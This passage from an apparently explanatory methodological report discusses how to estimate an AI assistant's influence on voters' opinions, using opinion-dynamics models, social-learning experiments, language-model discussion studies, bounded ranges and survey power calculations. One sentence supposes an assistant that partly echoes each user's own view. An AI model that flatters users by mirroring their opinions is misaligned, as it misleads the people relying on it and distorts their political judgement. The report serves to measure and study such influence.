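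| Rule | Shift from 0.2 | Shift from 0.5 | Shift from 0.8 | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, weight 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Everyone takes the same step | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Bounded confidence, weight 0.107 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

An analyst who has only the average belief could report a weight of 0.05 or 0.107, depending on which rule they assumed. With individual records, they can tell the rules apart, because the people whose beliefs are furthest from the assistant's move most under averaging and not at all under bounded confidence. If several rules fit about equally well, the analyst should report the weight under each.

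It also helps to fit the early and late waves separately, because the assistant's influence may change over time. In the discussions that Brockers and colleagues studied, most of the influence faded within a few exchanges. If an assistant's weight falls from 0.05 in the first year to 0.01 in the second, a single estimate for both years won't describe either year accurately.

### Whether people average at all

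The averaging rule itself needs testing on people. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and Bullo that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only one whose predictions researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. But Friedkin co-invented the model, and economists have run many experiments on DeGroot's rule.

In a typical economics experiment, a computer picks one of two answers and gives each participant a private hint that is usually right. Participants then guess the answer in repeated rounds, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses before each new one. Someone following DeGroot's rule adopts the majority guess from the previous round. The main alternative is a Bayesian, who works out which hints led to the guesses and avoids counting the same hint twice.

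Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran such an experiment with 665 Indian villagers and 350 Mexican university students, in groups of seven. When a tightly connected cluster agreed on the wrong answer and Bayesians would have changed their guess, the villagers kept the wrong answer 94.6 percent of the time and the students 30.3 percent. The researchers estimated that 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. Their count of how often people copied a better-informed neighbour is weaker evidence, because Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, show that copying is optimal under stricter conditions than the original paper stated.

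Grimm and Mengel (2020) found in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* that DeGroot's rule matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian rule, but that each rule correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 percent of the beliefs on which groups agreed. Participants also behaved differently when they knew more about the network, which DeGroot's rule doesn't allow for. They partly discounted neighbours whose information overlapped.

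That discount matters if several of a person's friends repeat what the same assistant told them. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reports an experiment with 1,040 people in which seeing others' guesses improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. This suggests that people often fail to notice when information is repeated. If so, someone who hears the assistant's claim from five friends may count it nearly five times.

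The newest test, reported in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), is the least favourable to averaging. More than 800 people played in networks of 18. Participants whose first guess put them in the minority among their neighbours often kept that guess, although under both rules they should have switched. The researchers then examined 462 third-round decisions by people who had followed both rules in the earlier rounds.

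| Which rule predicted a switch | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8 percent |
| DeGroot only | 5.1 percent |
| Bayesian only | 32.8 percent |
| Both | 42.1 percent |

Adding noise, extra self-weight or a mixture of the two types didn't make the models fit. In another version of the game, everyone knew that the best-connected person got no private hint, and others copied that person more often. The weight people give a source therefore depends on how they think it forms its opinion, so b could change if users learned, for example, that an assistant had started checking its answers against the news.

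These games have right answers and allow only two guesses, so they may exaggerate the problem. A participant whose confidence drops from 90 to 60 percent still makes the same guess. Friedkin and Johnsen's own experiments are closer to a political survey because they recorded graded opinions on questions without a right answer, but each group had only four people. Averaging is a reasonable working approximation for graded opinions, but there is little support for treating b as a fixed trait of a person.

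### Fits to discussions among language models

Researchers who study groups of language models know much more about their participants than an outsider knows about an assistant's users, because they choose who reads whose posts and what stance each participant starts with. They can also change a participant's opinion and see whether the estimate changes too. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of a model on messages about climate change, using messages with a different level of agreement for each version. Their method then estimated the opinion towards which each version was pulled. This estimate rose with the level of agreement in the training messages. That is better evidence than a close fit, because the researchers changed the cause and the estimate changed with it.

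Other quantities were hard to recover even under these conditions. Probine and colleagues tested whether agents gave more weight to those who already agreed with them. In the cases they examined, varying the strength of this tendency across its whole range changed the error by at most one percent, so the data hardly constrained it. A model with a separate weight for every link fitted the original discussions better but new ones little better, if at all. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the error in the predicted average rose from 0.249 with a few shared weights to 0.310 with separate ones. The prompts reminded each agent of its assigned stance before every post, yet the estimated stubbornness never exceeded 0.04.

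Even when researchers know the set-up, they don't know the true weights, because nobody decides how strongly a post should affect a language model. Only simulated data provide correct weights to compare with the estimate.

These studies also don't validate averaging for people, because their results don't even carry over from one language model to another. In the experiments by Probine and colleagues, the ratio of neighbours' influence to the shared pull ranged from 0.02 to 2.39, depending on the model and topic. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran debates on the same kinds of network with two models and found that the models changed their opinions in different ways. The researchers also set part of the update rule themselves, by programming an agent to move one step on a seven-point scale whenever it accepted an argument. Probine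 and colleagues warn against substituting language models for people without independent validation, and Brockers and colleagues leave open how their results relate to human behaviour.

### Why good forecasts don't establish influence

In several of Probine and colleagues' tests, the best opinion forecasts came from a model in which agents ignored each other, even though the actual agents were reading each other's posts. A forecast can be accurate because opinions persist or drift towards a common value, whatever the sources of influence are.

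A wrong weight can produce better forecasts than the right one. The table compares forecasts of the next survey answer in the survey-noise example.

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.145 |
| True weight of 0.05, true stance of 1 | 0.138 |
| Estimated weight of 0.24, implied stance of 0.53 | 0.131 |

The false weight of 0.24 gives more accurate forecasts because it also predicts the drift back towards the average that noise produces, so an analyst who chose between the two weights by forecasting accuracy would choose the wrong one.

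A close fit doesn't test a model if the equation would fit any data. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 trials in which people estimated quantities before and after communicating. In their main equation, the change in individuals' average squared error equals the change in the group average's squared error plus the change in the spread of estimates. The data fit closely, with a regression slope of 0.998 where the theory predicts 1. But the equation is true of any set of numbers, so it would also hold if people had replaced their estimates at random. Estimates did become more similar in 90 percent of trials, which averaging would explain, but so would many other processes. Pilgrim and Becker say they can't measure each person's influence with these data.

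### Reporting a range

A single figure hides the assumptions behind it. Manski's approach of adding assumptions one at a time makes them visible. Suppose users moved 0.010 further towards the assistant's stance than non-users between two waves, with a standard error of 0.003. The weight is then

b = (0.010 − other causes) / (distance from the stance × share of the effect that survives misreported use).

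The analyst might first assume that other causes account for 0 to 0.006 of the difference, that users started 0.3 to 0.5 away from the stance, and that 70 to 100 percent of the effect remains after misreporting. The analyst then uses further evidence to replace each range with a single value.

| Assumptions | Range for b | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| All three ranges | 0.008 to 0.048 | −0.010 to 0.076 |
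| Placebo questions put other causes at 0.002 | 0.016 to 0.038 | 0.004 to 0.067 |
| An audit also puts the distance at 0.4 | 0.020 to 0.029 | 0.005 to 0.050 |
| Donated histories also put the surviving share at 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.006 to 0.044 |

The last column gives the range within two standard errors of each estimate. If a report included only the bottom row, readers would see a weight of 0.025, clearly above zero, but not that this conclusion depends on the placebo questions. Without those questions, the range includes zero. A reader who distrusts the audit can use the second row instead.

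These ranges also assume that the assistant gives everyone the same answer. If half of each answer echoes the user's own view, b is twice as large.

### How many people a study needs

A power calculation gives the sample size needed for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For illustration, suppose one in eight people is exposed to the assistant, roughly the share of British voters who had asked a chatbot about their vote, and each shifts by 3.9 points out of 100, as in the pro-Harris trial. The population average then moves by 3.9/8, or about 0.49 points.

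If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and each wave questions new people, the number needed per wave is

n = 2 × 30² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.49² ≈ 59,000.

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a change when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If only a third of the shift lasts until the second wave, the study needs nine times as many people, or about 530,000 per wave.

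Following the same people helps a great deal. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a person's answers in the two waves.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| New people in each wave, change in the average | 59,000 per wave |
| Same people in both waves, change in the average | 12,000 |
| Same people, users compared with non-users | 1,700 |
| Same comparison, with misreported use hiding a third of the effect | 3,800 |

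If the true change is 0.49 points, an ordinary poll is far too small to detect it reliably. With 1,000 new people in each wave, a change in the average has to exceed about 2.6 points to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction will be more than five times the true change.

These figures allow only for sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't remove the effects of news or self-selection.
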